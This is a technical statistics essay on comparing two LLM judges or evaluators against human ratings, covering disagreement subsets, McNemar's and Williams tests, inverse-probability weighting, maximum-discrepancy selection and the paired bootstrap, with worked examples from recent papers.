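If two evaluators give a response the same score, a human rating of that response counts equally for or against both. A team that wants to know which evaluator is better can therefore save most of its labelling budget by collecting human ratings only where the evaluators differ. The results are easy to misread, because an evaluator that does well overall can fall below chance on these items.

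### Which items produce the gap

Standardise each set of scores over all n items by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (calculated with n, not n − 1). Call the results z1 and z2 for the two evaluators and zh for the humans. Pearson's r is then simply the average product of two standardised scores, so

r1h − r2h = (1/n) Σ z1·zh − (1/n) Σ z2·zh = (1/n) Σ (z1 − z2)·zh.

An item with z1 = z2 adds nothing to the gap, regardless of how humans rated it. The five responses from the first section show how the contributions from the other items add up.

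| Response | z1 | z2 | z1 − z2 | zh | (z1 − z2)·zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.41 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.57 | 0.57 | −0.71 | −0.40 |
| C | −0.71 | −0.42 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.71 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| E | 1.41 | 1.98 | −0.57 | 1.41 | −0.80 |

The last column sums to 0.50, and dividing by five gives 0.10, the difference between 0.90 and 0.80. Judge 1 gains its lead on responses A and D and loses part of it on B and E.

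Evaluators are cheap to run, so a team can calculate z1 − z2 for every item and then pay for human ratings where the difference is large. If all the scores follow a normal distribution, the 10% of items with the largest differences account for about 44% of the gap between the two correlations on average, while the half with the smallest differences accounts for about 7%.

Two evaluators with nearly identical scores cannot differ much in their correlation with humans. If z1 and z2 are their standardized scores and r12 is the correlation between them, the average of (z1 − z2)² is 2(1 − r12), and the gap between the evaluators' correlations with humans cannot exceed the square root of that. The limit is 0.66 when r12 = 0.78 and 0.20 when r12 = 0.98.

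### McNemar's test on two judges

When judges only pick the better of two responses, they either agree or disagree on each pair. Suppose judges A and B pick the same response in 880 of 1,000 pairs. People label the other 120, and judge A is right on 72 of them and judge B on 48. On the 880 pairs, both judges are right or both are wrong, so the gap in accuracy over all pairs is (72 − 48)/1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. On the 120 pairs alone, judge A's accuracy is 60% and judge B's is 40%, a gap of 20 points.

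McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether such a split is too uneven to be chance. If the judges are equally accurate, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. Let b be the number of pairs on which only A is right and c the number on which only B is right. For reasonably large counts,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 24 / √120 = 2.19,

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. A more cautious version subtracts 1 from the difference before dividing, which gives z = 2.10 and p = 0.036. Neither version uses the 880 pairs on which the judges agree, so 120 human labels are enough.

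A random sample of 120 pairs would contain only about 14 disagreements. If those disagreements split in the same proportion, z would be about 0.76 and p about 0.45. With random sampling, the team would have to label all 1,000 pairs to get as much evidence as the 120 disagreements provide.

The same lead is less certain when the judges disagree more often. If they differed on 300 of the 1,000 pairs and the split were 162 to 138, the gap would still be 2.4 points, but z would be 1.39 and p about 0.17. The two accuracies alone are therefore not enough to judge significance. In the BlenderWorld comparison, one judge was right on 122 of 147 pairs and the runner-up on 114. If the runner-up was right only on pairs the leader also got right, the split is 8 to 0 and the exact p is 0.008. If they were never wrong on the same pair, the split is 33 to 25 and p is about 0.29. Anyone who publishes such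 a comparison should report both disagreement counts, b and c.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to judges that predict where people would rather see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. For advertisements marked as sponsored, a small model fine-tuned on human preferences matched the human label in 50.54% of cases, compared with 48.14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose judge. The squared statistic, with the correction, was 6.9 (p = 0.0088). Because people could also declare a tie, two judges could disagree and both be wrong. Such cases count towards neither b nor c.

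That p-value is probably too low. McNemar's test assumes independent items, but the 3,714 test rows came from roughly 52 of the benchmark's 258 conversations. Each conversation supplied six pairs with six questions per pair, and a judge that misreads a conversation may get many of the questions about it wrong.

### What a disagreement subset cannot show

Judge A matches 60% of the 120 labels and judge B matches 40%, but these figures do not show how accurate either judge is overall. If both are right on 800 of the other 880 pairs, their overall accuracies are 87.2% and 84.8%. If both are right on only 440, their accuracies are 51.2% and 48.8%, close to guessing.

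The labels also don't show how often the judges differ in practice. If the 120 disagreements came from 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, z would still be 2.19, but the gap in accuracy would shrink to 0.24 percentage points, and a developer might reasonably choose the cheaper judge.

Correlations on the subset are just as hard to interpret. With each pair counted in both orders, judge A has r = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 on the subset and judge B has r = −0.20. The two values always have the same size and opposite signs because the judges pick opposite responses on every pair in the subset, which makes r12 equal to −1. Judge B's negative value doesn't mean that it does worse than chance on the full set of pairs.

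Graded scores produce a milder form of the same effect. Selecting items with large disagreements widens the spread of z1 − z2, unlike range restriction, which narrows the spread of the variable used for selection. The next table is for normally distributed scores, with items selected by the size of z1 − z2.

| Items | r12 | r1h | r2h | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
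| The 10% with the largest differences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| The 1% with the largest differences | −0.02 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Evaluator 1's correlation hardly changes, while evaluator 2's falls from 0.80 to 0.29. Someone who saw only the last row would think evaluator 2 is nearly useless.

A weaker evaluator's correlation with human preferences can drop below zero. With r1h = 0.50, r2h = 0.30 and the same r12, the correlations on the 10% of items with the largest differences are 0.63 and −0.03. In this model, the lower correlation turns negative when selection multiplies the variance of z1 − z2 by more than (r1h + r2h)/(r1h − r2h). Keeping the top 10% multiplies the variance by 4.4, which is above the limit of 4 for this pair but well below the limit of 17 for the pair in the table.

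### Weighting the sample back to all items

A team can estimate the figures for the full set if it also labels some of the items on which the evaluators agree and knows the probability πᵢ with which it picked each item. Inverse-probability weighting then gives each labelled item the weight wᵢ = 1/πᵢ, so an item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten items.

Suppose the team labels all 120 disagreements, with π = 1, and a random 88 of the 880 agreements, with π = 0.1. Both judges are right on 66 of those 88. Judge A's estimated accuracy is (72 + 10 × 66)/1,000 = 73.2%, and judge B's is (48 + 10 × 66)/1,000 = 70.8%.

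| Labels used | Judge A | Judge B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 disagreements | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| All 208, unweighted | 66.3% | 54.8% | 11.5 |
| All 208, weighted | 73.2% | 70.8% | 2.4 |

Each weighted accuracy has a standard error of about four points because 88 labels represent 880 pairs. This error does not affect the gap between the two judges, because both totals include the same 660 estimated successes, which cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

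For Pearson's r, the weights enter every sum:

r = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are weighted means too. The method fails if some items had no chance of selection, since no weight can make up for items that nobody could have labelled. Very small probabilities are also a problem. An item with a 1% chance counts as 100 items, so a single odd rating can change the result.

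Sampling items at random, with a higher probability where the evaluators differ more, avoids both extremes as long as every item has a reasonable chance of being drawn. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) derives the sampling probabilities that give a test between two models the most power for a fixed number of labels. The method can be used to compare any current model with a possible replacement when labels cost money and predictions are free.

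### Selection before and after the human labels

The 72 to 48 split is fair evidence because the team chose the pairs using only the judges' verdicts. The rule treated both judges alike and did not depend on which one was right. Selection that depends on the human labels could favor one judge.

Suppose two judges are equally good and the 120 disagreements split 60 to 60. A researcher who favours judge A rereads the 60 labels that went against it and drops 20 of them as doubtful. The split is now 60 to 40 in A's favour, with z = 2.0 and p = 0.046. Each deletion may be defensible, but the researcher never looked for doubtful labels among those that favoured A. To avoid this bias, someone who cannot see the judges' verdicts should check all 120 labels.

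The bias can be larger when a developer collects the current evaluator's failures and tests a replacement on them. For the 1,000 pairs in the example, weighting gives an estimate of 660 that both judges get right and 220 that both get wrong. Judge A is also wrong on the 48 that only B gets right, for a total of 268. On those 268 pairs, A scores 0% because they were chosen for its errors, and B scores 48/268, or 18%. B looks like an improvement although it is the worse judge. Any other replacement that got even one of these pairs right would also look better than A.

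Choosing the cut-off for a "large" disagreement after seeing the labels can also bias the result. If a team tries the top 5%, 10% and 20% of items and reports only the largest gap between the evaluators' correlations, that gap tends to overstate the true difference, because it may be the largest partly by chance.

### Maximum-discrepancy selection

The practice of searching for the items on which two evaluators differ most comes from research on image quality. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared two formulas that rate a distorted image against the original, mean squared error and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Their procedure created the test images:

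1. Add random noise to an image.
2. Alter the noisy image so that formula 1 keeps giving it the same score while formula 2's score rises as far as possible. Then start again and push formula 2's score as low as possible.
3. Repeat with the two formulas in opposite roles.
4. Show people each pair of altered images and ask which one looks better.

If people easily see a difference between two images that a formula scores as equal, the formula has failed. Five viewers judged 200 pairs. At medium and high levels of distortion, they found it much easier to tell apart images with equal mean squared error than images with equal SSIM, so the result favored SSIM. Wang and Simoncelli noted that such a test can refute one model without fully validating the other.

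Computer-made images can look unnatural, and creating them requires the gradients of both models being compared. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020) instead searched a collection of 99,624 images. Each of 16 models took a turn as "defender" against each of the others as "attacker". The search looked for pairs of images that the defender scored alike and the attacker scored as differently as possible, which produced 1,440 pairs for people to judge. A model that is accurate on most images but fails on a few rare ones does well as an attacker and badly as a defender. Ma and colleagues therefore regard the method as a complement to measures of overall fit.

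The method was also tested on a smaller collection in which every image had a human score. The rankings from the selected pairs had Spearman correlations of 0.95 (attack) and 0.94 (defence) with a ranking by ordinary prediction error. But the method's rankings on the two collections correlated at only 0.62 (attack) and 0.73 (defence). Here, changing the images affected the ranking more than switching from ordinary testing to maximum-discrepancy selection did.

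*I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended the idea to image classifiers by searching unlabelled images for those on which the classifiers disagree most. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. They picked the instructions to which two models gave the least similar responses and asked people which response was better. They also penalised instructions that resembled those already picked, which kept the test from filling up with one type of failure. Their method compares systems, not evaluators, but the same penalty would be useful for a disagreement subset.

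Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the method to reward models. For two responses a₁ and a₂ to the same prompt, they measured the discrepancy between reward models A and B as

| [s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)] |,

after rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. Ten reward models scored five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which form 10,000 pairs of responses. For each of the 45 combinations of two reward models, they kept the ten pairs with the largest discrepancy, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response. On a check of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

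The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs and the worst on 24.9%. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so the average over all models must be 50%. The ten published figures average 49.9%, and ten much better reward models would also average about 50%, so these figures are not accuracies in the usual sense.

The ranking differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark, where the model that came last here did much better. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks can overestimate robustness. Their evidence also fits a less serious weakness, because ten pairs out of 10,000 are extreme cases and a model can fail on those while doing well on the rest. Weighting cannot show how serious the weakness is, because all other pairs had zero probability of being selected.

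The rescaling may also have affected the ranking, because it uses each model's highest and lowest scores. Suppose most of a model's scores lie between 0 and 10 but one response gets −90. A 5-point difference then becomes 0.05 after rescaling, instead of 0.5. The largest discrepancies will mostly be pairs on which the other model has a strong preference, and a model is more likely to be right when its preference is strong. Dividing by the standard deviation instead, as in the gap identity, makes the selection less sensitive to one extreme score.

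Rankings from the selected pairs were stable over five runs, while rankings from ten random pairs per combination varied much more. This is expected because two models that disagree on 12% of pairs would differ on only about one of ten random pairs. But stability doesn't prove that the ranking is right for ordinary use, because the selection rule picks the same kind of extreme pair in every run.

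### Reporting results on disputed items

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why LLM judges disagree. They collected verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of responses and selected the 11,524 pairs (23%) on which at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict chose the less popular response. They based this selection only on the judges' verdicts, not on the human or other reference labels.

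On average, two judges agreed on 74.0% of all pairs, 49.8% of the selected pairs and 81.1% of the rest. Cao and colleagues point out that the selection explains the low agreement on the selected pairs. If all 21 judges give a verdict, the rule allows splits from 7–14 to 10–11, so the chance that two randomly chosen judges agree is between 48% and 53%. Weighting the two groups by their reported sizes nearly reproduces the overall average: 0.23 × 49.8% + 0.77 × 81.1% = 73.9%.

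The rule for selecting the disagreement subset kept 7.7% of the pairs from RewardBench but 43.1% of those from IF-RewardBench, a test of how well responses follow instructions. A disagreement subset can therefore contain a different mix of tasks from the full set, which may account for part of the change in an evaluator's results between the two.

The judges often agreed about the qualities of two responses, such as which was more specific, even when they chose different winners. They agreed on these qualities 85.9% of the time when the analysis counted only judgments that stayed the same after the two responses swapped places, and 69.5% of the time without that filter. Many disagreements about the winner therefore seem to be partly about which qualities matter most. Reference labels also differ in which qualities they reward. The wordier response matched the label in 79% of pairs from one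 dataset with AI-generated preferences, but in only 27% of pairs from a benchmark with a different kind of label. When judges disagree, one that tends to choose long answers could match the label more often than the others on the first dataset and less often on the second.

For a smaller study, Cao and colleagues picked 21 pairs on which the LLM judges disagreed and two control pairs, and asked seven people to assess them. Two raters chose the same response in 57.6% of comparisons on the 21 disputed pairs and in all comparisons on the controls. They agreed on 92.8% of questions about specific qualities of the disputed pairs. Cao and colleagues state that these cases show the pattern can occur in human judgments but "do not estimate its prevalence in a random population". They also warn that two controls are very few and that answering the overall question first may have influenced the later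 answers.

That wording fits the evidence, because the researchers chose cases where the differences between responses would be easy to inspect. Still, the low agreement is a warning about comparing evaluators on disputed items. If people are often divided on the same pairs as the judges, a single rating is a weak guide to which judge is right. A team that has labelled all its disagreements can get more evidence by adding raters or by running both judges on new pairs to find more.

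## Testing the gap between two correlations with a formula

Even if two evaluators are equally good, one will almost always have a higher correlation with human scores. To test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, a team needs only each evaluator's correlation with the human scores (r1h and r2h), the correlation between the two evaluators (r12), and the number of items (n). Many published comparisons omit this test or report one that tests something else.

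### Tests that answer another question

The most common substitute for testing the gap is a p-value for a single correlation, which tests the null hypothesis that the evaluator's scores have no linear relation to the human ones (r = 0). In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge with human ratings on 100 outputs. They found correlations of 0.884 for factuality (p = 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴) and 0.861 for fluency (p = 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰), and took these results as evidence that the judge is reliable.

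The p-values add almost no information to the high correlations, because the test statistic, t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), grows with the number of outputs. A mediocre judge with r = 0.30 would also reach a p-value of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ on some 1,400 outputs, and with 100 outputs any r above 0.20 is significant. A confidence interval is more informative, and for factuality it runs from about 0.83 to 0.92.

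Graham and Baldwin warn against comparing two such p-values. Suppose that on 100 items evaluator 1 has r = 0.22 (p = 0.03) and evaluator 2 has r = 0.17 (p = 0.09). Only the first correlation is significant, but the gap between them is just 0.05. If r12 is 0.5, a proper test of the gap gives p = 0.61.

Comparing separate confidence intervals can hide a significant difference. With 100 items, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.83, and a correlation of 0.68 has one of 0.56 to 0.77. The intervals overlap widely, yet the gap is significant (p = 0.008) if the two evaluators correlate with each other at 0.9, because much of their shared chance variation cancels when one correlation is subtracted from the other. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but when they do overlap, the gap may or may not be significant.

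A third mistake is to read a non-significant result as proof that two evaluators are equivalent. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to mark answers from question-answering systems as right or wrong, then compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of human annotators in 15 combinations of system and benchmark, each with 100 answers. McNemar's test found a significant difference in only one combination, and the paper describes the judge's verdicts on one of the systems as "statistically equivalent" to human ones.

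In ten of the 15 combinations, the judge and the humans disagreed on five answers or fewer. Even if all five disagreements go the same way, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the test could not have reached 0.05 in any of these combinations. The one significant result came from six disagreements that all went the same way. Across all five benchmarks for that system, the judge was stricter than the humans on 19 answers and more lenient on two, which gives an exact p of about 0.0002. Menschikov and colleagues mention that the judge is slightly stricter on average.

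McNemar's test also checks only whether the judge and the humans accept answers equally often. If they disagreed on 50 of 100 answers, 25 in each direction, p would be 1. The judge's raw agreement with the human majority, 91% to 98%, is much better evidence for the judge.

To show equivalence, a team must first choose the largest difference it would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of five percentage points, only three of the 15 published intervals would pass. One of the others runs from −1.4 to 9.4 points, so that judge could be more than nine points too strict.

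### The Williams test

r1h and r2h are dependent correlations, because they come from the same items and share the human scores. If a sample happens to contain many responses that are easy to assess, both correlations will probably be too high. The gap therefore varies less from sample to sample than it would if each evaluator had scored its own set of responses. How much less depends mainly on r12.

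Williams's test, published in 1959 as a modification of an earlier one by Hotelling, takes this into account. The statistic is

t = (r1h − r2h) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r12)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r12)³],

where r̄ = (r1h + r2h)/2 and

K = 1 − r12² − r1h² − r2h² + 2 × r12 × r1h × r2h.

If the two correlations are equal in the population, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Any statistics program can calculate the p-value from this distribution. For large n, the two-sided p-value is below 0.05 when t is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96.

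The numerator contains the gap itself and grows with the square root of the number of items. K measures how much the three sets of scores vary independently of each other. It also equals (1 − r12²)(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in human scores that the best weighted sum of the two evaluators' scores accounts for. The last term under the root, r̄²(1 − r12)³, is a small correction that nearly vanishes when r12 is high. Without it, the formula simplifies to

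t ≈ (r1h − r2h) / √[2(1 − r12)(1 − R²)/(n − 3)].

The factor 2(1 − r12) is the average squared difference between the evaluators' standardised scores, the same quantity that limited the size of the gap in the previous section. It shrinks as the evaluators become more similar, so the test can detect smaller gaps. The factor 1 − R² is the share of the variance in the human scores that neither evaluator explains. It stays close to 1 when both correlations are weak, which makes gaps between weak evaluators hard to detect.

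For the two judges that scored five responses in the first section, r1h = 0.90, r2h = 0.80 and r12 = 0.78. K is 0.0648 and the numerator is 0.10 × √(4 × 1.78) = 0.267. The denominator is √(2 × 0.0648 × 4/2 + 0.7225 × 0.0106) = 0.517, so t = 0.52 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.66. With 50 responses, the same three correlations would give t = 2.47 and p = 0.02.

K can't be negative, so a negative value means that at least one of the three correlations is wrong or comes from different items. Graham and Baldwin state that r12 must be positive whenever both evaluators correlate positively with humans, but this holds only if r1h² + r2h² is greater than 1. For example, two evaluators that correlate with humans at 0.34 and 0.275 could correlate with each other at anything from −0.81 to almost 1.

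### Results for translation metrics

Graham and Baldwin introduced the test to the evaluation of translation metrics in 2014. At the time, researchers routinely tested whether one translation system was better than another, but hardly ever did the same for metrics. They applied it to the metrics from the 2012 WMT contest in seven language pairs.

The share of metric pairs with a significant difference ranged from 3% for Czech-to-English to 82% for English-to-French. Metrics significantly outperformed BLEU in only 34% of comparisons with it, and none did so in every language pair. This was sobering because developers had proposed many of these metrics as replacements for BLEU. However, failing to beat BLEU significantly on a few systems doesn't prove that a metric is no better.

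In Spanish-to-English, about 60% of the pairs of metrics differed significantly. TerrorCat had the highest correlation with human judgments but was not significantly better than the next four metrics. This may be partly because it correlated less with the other metrics, most of which correlated with each other above 0.9. A lead is harder to confirm when two metrics are less correlated. Graham and Baldwin therefore advise against ranking metrics by their number of significant wins, since a metric would win more tests than an equally good one just because it correlates more strongly with the others.

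Graham and Baldwin used one-sided tests, to test only whether metric A was better than metric B. A one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one when the gap has the expected sign. This is fair if the researcher names the expected winner before seeing the scores. But they tested each pair in both directions, so a threshold of 0.05 was in effect a two-sided threshold of 0.10. With the usual two-sided threshold, even fewer differences would have been significant.

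### GroupToM-Bench and the missing correlation

The same question arises whenever a team chooses an LLM judge by its correlation. In *GroupToM-Bench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to score open-ended answers about group behaviour from 0 to 100. Experts scored 100 responses without seeing the judges' scores. GPT-5 correlated with the experts at 0.76, Qwen3 Max at 0.71 and Gemini-3-pro at 0.68, and Tang and colleagues chose GPT-5 because its correlation was the highest. The p-value they give for GPT-5, below 0.001, tests whether its correlation differs from zero, not whether it differs from the other judges' correlations.

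Their main results give no correlations between the judges, so the next table tries three values of r12.

| r12 | GPT-5 vs. Qwen3 Max (gap 0.05) | GPT-5 vs. Gemini-3-pro (gap 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | t = 0.93, p = 0.35 | t = 1.45, p = 0.15 |
| 0.8 | t = 1.23, p = 0.22 | t = 1.94, p = 0.056 |
| 0.9 | t = 1.70, p = 0.09 | t = 2.71, p = 0.008 |

GPT-5's lead over Qwen3 Max is not significant at any of these values of r12, and would be significant only if r12 were above about 0.93. Its lead over Gemini-3-pro is far from significant at 0.6, just short of significant at 0.8 and clearly significant at 0.9. The three published correlations are therefore not enough to tell whether GPT-5 is better than Gemini-3-pro at this task; readers also need r12 for each pair of judges they compare.

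A reader without r12 may be tempted to use Fisher's test for independent samples, which doesn't need it. The test first transforms each correlation to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which stretches the scale near 1, where sample correlations vary less. It then divides the difference by its standard error, √[2/(n − 3)] when both samples have n items. For GPT-5 and Qwen3 Max, the transformed values are 0.996 and 0.887, so the test gives (0.996 − 0.887)/0.144 = 0.76 and p = 0.45. For GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro it gives 1.16 and p = 0.24. The test is correct if each evaluator scored different items, for example in two separate studies on random samples from the same population. On shared items it usually misses gaps that the Williams test would detect.

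Published correlations between judges vary too widely to fill in the missing value with confidence. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), four judges from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families scored 250 answers to questions about images, using a checklist for each question. The correlations between judges ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro at 0.90. If GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro correlated as strongly in GroupToM-Bench, GPT-5's lead over Gemini would be real and its lead over Qwen3 Max would remain doubtful. But Choi and colleagues picked 50 answers from each fifth of the score range, which probably spread the scores more than a random sample would have and raised the correlations. Two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* correlated at only 0.53.

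The uncertainty about Qwen3 Max matters because correlation wasn't the only consideration in choosing a judge. GPT-5 is one of the 11 models the benchmark ranks, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may slightly favour its own style. Qwen3 Max isn't on the list, though three smaller Qwen models are. If a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, a team could reasonably prefer the judge less likely to be biased towards a ranked model, or the cheaper one.

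### Two local judges

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports all the numbers needed for the test. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 responses from a small language model. Qwen's scores had a correlation of 0.340 with the average human rating, LLaMA's had a correlation of 0.275, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other. The article concludes that Qwen performed better overall.

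K is 0.626, the numerator is 0.065 × √(299 × 1.531) = 1.391 and the denominator is 1.127. The test gives t = 1.23 with 297 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.22, so Qwen's higher correlation could easily be due to chance. The evidence for Qwen is much stronger on mean absolute error, which was 18.6 points for Qwen and 27.7 for LLaMA, with confidence intervals that are far apart. LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points too high, an error that doesn't affect its correlation.

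The overall figures also hide large differences between types of question. On mathematics, Qwen's correlation was 0.506 and LLaMA's was 0.026. On instruction following, LLaMA's was 0.462 and Qwen's was 0.154. Each category has 60 responses. Assuming that r12 is also 0.531 within each category, the test gives t = 4.58 (p < 0.001) for mathematics and t = 2.72 (p = 0.009) for instruction following. These are the two largest of five gaps, so the p-values somewhat overstate the evidence for them. Even so, a developer who needs a judge for mathematics has a stronger reason to choose Qwen than the overall correlations give.

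### Steiger's test, Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin's test, and Zou's interval

Other methods combine Fisher's transformation with an allowance for shared items. They use the correlation between the sampling errors of r1h and r2h, which is approximately

c = [(r12 − ½ × r1h × r2h)(1 − r12² − r1h² − r2h²) + r12³] / [(1 − r1h²)(1 − r2h²)].

For GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro with r12 = 0.8, c is 0.63, so a new sample that raised one judge's correlation by luck would usually raise the other's too.

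Steiger's test, from 1980, divides the difference between the two transformed correlations by its standard error:

Z = (z1 − z2) × √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2c̄),

where c̄ is c with both r1h and r2h replaced by their average. With c̄ = 0, this is Fisher's test for independent samples. The p-value comes from the normal distribution.

Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin proposed a version in 1992 that is easier to calculate by hand:

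Z = (z1 − z2) × √{(n − 3) / [2(1 − r12)h]},

where h = (1 − fm)/(1 − m), m is the average of r1h² and r2h², and f = (1 − r12)/[2(1 − m)], or 1 if that is smaller. They also extended it to comparisons of more than two evaluators.

The choice among these tests rarely matters, while ignoring the shared items does. The table gives two-sided p-values.

| Test | GPT-5 vs. Gemini-3-pro, r12 = 0.8 | GPT-5 vs. Gemini-3-pro, r12 = 0.9 | Qwen2.5 vs. LLaMA-3 |
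|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| Steiger | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.22 |
| Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.22 |
| Fisher, independent samples | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

A p-value doesn't tell a developer how large the gap might be. Zou's method, from 2007, gives a confidence interval for the gap in three steps:

1. Calculate a 95% interval for each correlation. Transform r to z, add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). Call the limits l1 and u1 for evaluator 1, and l2 and u2 for evaluator 2.
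2. Calculate c from the three correlations.
3. Combine them:

lower limit = r1h − r2h − √[(r1h − l1)² + (u2 − r2h)² − 2c(r1h − l1)(u2 − r2h)]

upper limit = r1h − r2h + √[(u1 − r1h)² + (r2h − l2)² − 2c(u1 − r1h)(r2h − l2)]

The lower limit combines how far r1h may be too high with how far r2h may be too low. The last term reduces this combined distance because the two errors tend to go in the same direction. The interval need not be symmetric around the gap.

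The separate intervals for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro are 0.662 to 0.832 and 0.558 to 0.773. The interval for the gap between them is −0.002 to 0.174 if r12 = 0.8 and 0.021 to 0.156 if r12 = 0.9. For GPT-5's lead over Qwen3 Max, the interval is −0.031 to 0.139 if r12 = 0.8. The interval for the gap between the two local judges is −0.038 to 0.168, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for LLaMA to a substantial one for Qwen.

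Such intervals are most useful when a test is not significant. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) is among the few papers to apply the Williams test to LLM judges. Two people and two LLMs, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated chatbot responses, and the tests used 40 items. In most comparisons, people agreed significantly better with the LLMs than with word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. The differences among the human and LLM raters were mostly not significant, and Zhang and Traum conclude that the raters' evaluations are "statistically indistinguishable".

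In one of the paper's own comparisons, however, the second person's ratings correlated with the first person's at 0.555 but with DeepSeek's at only 0.309. Its table gives t = 2.18 and p = 0.035 for this gap, but the Williams formula gives t = 1.93 and p = 0.06 for the printed correlations (r12, between the first person and DeepSeek, is 0.571). The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker than the table suggests. Zou's interval for the gap runs from −0.01 to 0.52. With 40 items, DeepSeek may match the second person as well as another human does, or far worse.

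### Normal scores and independent items

All these formulas assume that the three sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, but evaluation data often don't. Ratings from 1 to 5 cluster at the top of the scale, and a few very bad responses can produce extreme values. The formulas usually still work well enough for weak correlations or slight departures from normality, but outliers can make their standard errors much too small.

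The local judges' intervals provide a check on the formula. If scores were normal, the 95% interval for Qwen's correlation of 0.340 would be 0.24 to 0.44. The study resampled the responses, which doesn't require normal scores, and got 0.18 to 0.49, an interval more than 50% wider. LLaMA's interval was about 25% wider than the formula implies. The p-value of 0.22 for the gap between the two judges' correlations may therefore be too low, although their separate intervals don't show by how much.

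Like McNemar's test, the formulas assume independent items. The 300 responses in this study are three answers to each of 100 questions, so a judge's errors on them may not be independent. In the worst case, the three answers to a question provide no more information than one, and n is effectively 100. The gap between Qwen and LLaMA then has t = 0.71 and p = 0.48 instead of 0.22. The mathematics result weakens from t = 4.58 to 2.50 (p = 0.02), and LLaMA's lead on instruction following is no longer significant (t = 1.48, p = 0.16). The correct values probably lie between these and the ones that assume independence.

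The right n also depends on the level at which the correlation is computed. For a system-level correlation, n is the number of systems. An average of within-prompt correlations has no single n, so the Williams test doesn't apply to it.

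## Testing the gap by resampling

The formulas derive the standard error of the gap by assuming that scores are normally distributed. Resampling methods estimate it directly from the scores. The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing items and records how much the gap varies. The permutation test randomly swaps the two evaluators' scores and records how large a gap arises by chance. Both methods need every score instead of just three correlations, but they require no new human ratings or evaluator runs.

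### The paired bootstrap

Suppose that humans and two evaluators have scored the same n items. The paired bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw n items at random with replacement. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate r1h and r2h on this sample, using the same items for both.
3. Store the gap, r1h − r2h.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, for example 10,000.
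5. Sort the stored gaps and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% confidence interval.

The gap is significant at the 0.05 level if the interval doesn't contain zero. To get a p-value, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) takes the share of bootstrap results on each side of zero and doubles the smaller share.

For the five responses in the first section, one sample might be A, A, C, D and E. On this sample, judge 1 has a correlation of 0.97 and judge 2 has 0.80, so the gap is 0.17. On the sample B, B, C, D and E, the correlations are 0.77 and 0.84, and the gap is −0.06.

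Each resample must use the same responses for both evaluators, so that the sampling error they share largely cancels in the gap. The Williams test also assumes a shared sample. For example, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro correlated with experts at 0.76 and 0.68 on 100 responses. If r12 is 0.8, the standard error of the gap is about 0.043 with shared samples and 0.068 with separate ones, so separate samples would make the interval 60% wider than it should be.

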